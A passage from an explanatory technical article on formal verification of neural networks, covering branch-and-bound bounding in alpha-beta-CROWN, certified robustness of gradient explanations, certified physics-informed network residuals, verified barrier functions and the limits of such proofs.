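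Linear limits also suit smooth units. As the input to a tanh unit rises from 1 to 2, its slope falls from 0.42 to 0.07, so an interval containing every slope must be 0.35 wide. Two parallel sloping lines can enclose the same slope curve with a gap of only about 0.065. For a ReLU that might be on or off, Vertovec and colleagues' limits on the slope are the constants 0 and 1, the same as with intervals, so the main way to tighten them is to split the region into smaller parts.

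### Branch and bound

Branch and bound automates the splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN, applies it. The program first searches for a counterexample by following the slope of the condition downhill from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes limits for the whole region. It then splits any region that the limits leave undecided and tries again on each part. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

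The simplest way to split a region is to halve its longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer to split the side along which the computed lower limit changes most, although this does not always help. Computing one set of limits takes about as long as an ordinary backward pass, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once.

However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every side of a box once produces 4 boxes with two inputs, 16 with four and 256 with eight. Three million boxes allow about 1,700 divisions along each side with two inputs, but only about 42 with four and 6 with eight. For a 784-pixel image, halving every side once would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes.

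A verifier can use larger boxes where the constraint holds by a wider margin, so the amount of computation also depends on that margin. Suppose the slope of a function is x² for x between −1 and 2, and the verifier has to prove that the slope is never negative. If it computes the slope as the product x·x, the lower limit on a small box from −p to q around zero is −pq. This is negative however small the box is, and repeated halving never places a boundary exactly at zero, so the search never finishes. But if a slope of −0.0001 is tolerable, the proof is complete once pq is at most 0.0001.

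The same difficulty arises with a Lyapunov function V. At the target state, V and its rate of change are zero, so the condition holds with no margin. Li and colleagues therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the target when they verify V in continuous time. The proof then guarantees that the machine reaches the neighbourhood and stays there, but not that it settles exactly at the target.

### Certified explanations

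An attacker can try to make an explanation misleading by altering the input slightly to change the gradient. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) prove limits on how much such an attack can change the gradient. They allow every input feature to change by up to ε and follow the resulting intervals through the forward and backward passes, which gives a lower and upper limit for each entry of the gradient. The calculation takes about as long as four forward passes.

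Suppose a gradient has two entries, the first of which must lie between 0.1 and 0.3 and the second between −0.2 and 0.1. An attacker wants the explanation (0, 1), which gives all the weight to the second feature. The closest gradient within the limits is (0.1, 0.1), and its mean squared difference from the target is (0.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 0.41. If success requires a difference of 0.04 or less, no permitted change to the input can succeed.

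Splitting isn't practical with hundreds of inputs, so Wicker and colleagues train networks whose gradient limits are already narrow. They add the total width of the gradient's intervals to the training loss. A width of zero means the gradient is constant around the training example, so penalizing the width strongly pushes the network towards a linear function.

The researchers tested the method on two financial data sets, handwritten digits and three sets of medical images. On the financial data, the attacker tried to make gender one of the five features with the largest gradients. On the images, the attacker tried to move the explanation to a small square near a corner. Only networks trained with the new method received useful certificates on all six data sets. An ordinary network for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays resisted the attacks the researchers tried, but the calculated limits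 on its gradients were too wide to prove that every attack would fail.

The certificates reduced accuracy on images but not on the financial data. Each increase of 0.01 in the change allowed during training lowered accuracy by about 2% for the digits, 3% for the chest X-rays and 5% for colour pictures of skin conditions, which have 2,352 input features. For one fully connected digit network, the certificate covered every possible image. This may have been easier because the corners of digit images are usually black, so a network can ignore them while losing little accuracy.

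The method also covers changes to the weights. On the medical images, Wicker and colleagues tested it for changes of up to 2.5% in each weight. They note that a network outside the certified range can always have a corrupted gradient, so the certificate does not rule out larger edits of the kind ProGrad could make. The certificate also does not show that the original explanation identified the right features.

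### Certified physical residuals

A PINN usually has few inputs, such as one position and time, which makes splitting much more practical, but its residual often contains second derivatives. Eiras and colleagues' method, ∂-CROWN, first bounds the values entering each unit, then uses those limits to bound the first derivatives, and uses both sets of limits to bound the second derivatives. It substitutes limits it has already computed, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of layers rather than the square of that number, as it would if the method carried every limit all the way back.

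The verifier then has to combine the derivatives into a residual. For example, Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, has the residual

r = ∂û/∂t + û·∂û/∂x − (0.01/π)·∂²û/∂x².

The middle term multiplies two quantities that vary over the region, so its limits need the same treatment of products as the layer Jacobians.

Bounding the terms separately can give a range that is much too wide. The earlier estimate for the heated rod, sin(πx)·exp(−9t), has a time derivative between −9 and 0 and a second derivative in position between −9.87 and 0. With κ = 1, subtracting these intervals puts the residual between −9 and 9.87. But both derivatives are multiples of the same temperature, so the true residual lies between 0 and 0.87. Linear bounds and smaller regions can capture much of this dependence between the derivatives.

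Eiras and colleagues consider a network correct if the error in the starting values, the error at the boundaries and the residual all stay within chosen tolerances throughout the region. They applied the method to the Burgers, Schrödinger, Allen–Cahn and diffusion-sorption equations, and report tight certificates. The certificates are for fully connected networks.

They certify the residual because no method bounds the error in the solution for every differential equation. For ordinary differential equations, *Certified machine learning* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022) derives a rigorous upper limit on the prediction error. The same residual can lead to very different errors in the solution, as in the earlier example of u′ = −u and u′ = u.

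For linear problems, *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* instead compares the network's predicted values with a conventional numerical solution on a grid. It can calculate the error relative to that solution at a chosen point. The final error bound also includes terms for the difference between the grid and the continuous equation, so it can remain large on a coarse grid even when the network closely matches the grid solution.

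### Verified barrier functions

For a learned barrier function, a verifier has to prove that B is negative on unsafe states and that the barrier condition holds wherever B ≥ 0. Vertovec and colleagues bound B and its gradient as described above, and replace the machine's dynamics with a linear approximation that has a proven limit on its error. They then use the McCormick inequalities to turn the products of gradient and dynamics into linear expressions.

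The method divides the states into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. A linear function reaches its lowest value over a triangle at one of the corners, so the verifier only has to check the corners. If the result is inconclusive, the verifier splits the triangle across its longest edge. Most of the splitting happened where B or the barrier condition was close to zero.

Vertovec and colleagues tested six systems with two to four state variables. They compared their verifier with dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear inequalities, on the same tanh networks:

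| Units in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | Not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Not applicable |

In the first case, the new verifier was about 380 times as fast. Part of the speedup comes from the graphics processor, which can bound many regions at once. Li and colleagues say that solvers like dReal scale poorly partly because they make limited use of such hardware.

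The table also shows that the total time depends on both the time per region and the number of regions. The largest network took about 16 milliseconds per region, compared with about 1 millisecond for the network in the first row. The hardest case used a small network and took under a millisecond per region, but it needed more than 300 times as many regions as the largest network. A smaller network would therefore have helped little in that case unless it also made the condition easier to prove.

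α,β-CROWN can verify barrier functions without a separate method for gradients. It represents a calculation as a graph of simple operations, such as additions, multiplications and tanh. When a condition contains a Jacobian, the program adds the operations of the backward pass to the graph. It can then bound the gradient in the same way as any other output. A developer can change the network or the dynamics without deriving new limits by hand, provided the program supports the operations.

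The program accepts only box-shaped regions, while the set B ≥ 0 may have any shape. Li and colleagues therefore use it to prove that, for every state in a surrounding box, either the barrier condition holds or B is negative. The condition also contains a maximum over the set of allowed actions. Because dB/dt is linear in the action, the maximum lies at a corner of that set, so the program needs to check only the corners. For a car that can brake at 0 to 5 m/s², the corners are 0 and 5.

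### Training until the proof succeeds

Verifiers can also guide training, because the limits they compute change smoothly enough with the network's weights for training to improve them directly. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, training this way produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the training loss itself as a proof. It studies machines whose controller is already fixed, so there is no action to choose. A barrier certificate is a function B that separates the states a machine can start in from the unsafe ones. In the paper's sign convention, B is positive on unsafe states and at most zero on starting states, and it must decrease over time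 wherever it equals zero. A machine that begins in a starting state can then never enter an unsafe one.

Some training methods compute the loss from guaranteed limits over whole sets of states. If the upper limit on dB/dt is 0.3 in a region where B might be zero, that region adds slightly more than 0.3 to the loss. The loss reaches zero only when every limit satisfies its requirement, so training can stop there without a separate verification step. At each training step, the program has to find the surface B = 0 again. It splits the states into smaller regions and discards those that cannot contain a zero.

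The researchers tested 13 systems with two to nine state variables, each with ten random starting networks. All 130 runs succeeded. The table compares some average times with FOSSIL, a program that alternates training with verification:

| Dynamics | State variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s |
| Non-polynomial | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |
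| Polynomial | 3 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Non-polynomial | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s |

FOSSIL succeeded in eight of its ten runs on the eight-variable system. But it was much faster on the two-variable system in the last row, where set-based training took longest. The shape of the dynamics mattered more than the number of state variables.

The perfect success rate also depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. In a separate comparison, Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried three small designs with five to ten units per layer. For the linear system with four variables, a single linear layer always worked, while the larger networks succeeded in 30% to 90% of runs. For the two-variable system in the last row, the single layer never worked. The deepest design succeeded in up to 90% of runs, but failed every time with two of the four tested ways of splitting the states.

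None of these experiments combines the larger networks with the higher numbers of state variables. Vertovec and colleagues verified a network with 512 hidden units, but none of their systems had more than four state variables. Kranzlmüller and colleagues reached nine state variables, but the designs in their comparison had at most ten units per layer. The certificates for images handle 2,352 inputs, but they cover much smaller regions around individual pictures. Many robots have more than nine state variables, so verifying a barrier function for a whole robot may require a simpler model or separate proofs for its parts.

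### Errors that a proof does not cover

A proof about a barrier function holds only for the dynamics the developer gave the verifier, so it does not cover the wet road described earlier. The developer can allow for such a road by asking for a proof that covers every braking strength from 4 to 5 m/s². The verifier would then reject d − v²/10 but could accept d − v²/8. Li and colleagues treat disturbances similarly, as additional inputs with known limits. Each disturbance adds a dimension that the verifier may have to split. The proof still does not apply if the road is more slippery than the developer assumed.

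The specification can be wrong even if the model is right. Suppose d is the distance from the wall to a sensor mounted one metre behind the front bumper. The set d ≥ 0 includes states in which the bumper has already hit the wall, so a verifier's proof that the car stays in this set would be correct but would not rule out a collision. Similarly, a certified residual for a rod with κ = 1 gives no direct guarantee about a rod made of a different metal, and a certificate that rules out explanations in the corners of a picture does not rule out a misleading explanation elsewhere in it.

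The machine may also leave the region that the verifier examined. In one of Vertovec and colleagues' systems, a cart carrying a pole, the safe set keeps the cart within two metres of the centre, but the region contains only states in which the pole leans by at most 30 degrees. If the pole tips further, the verified condition no longer applies, even if the cart is still near the centre. For Lyapunov functions in continuous time, Li and colleagues add a check that the state cannot leave through the sides of the box while V is below the certified level. Without such a check, the developer needs another argument that the machine stays inside the region.
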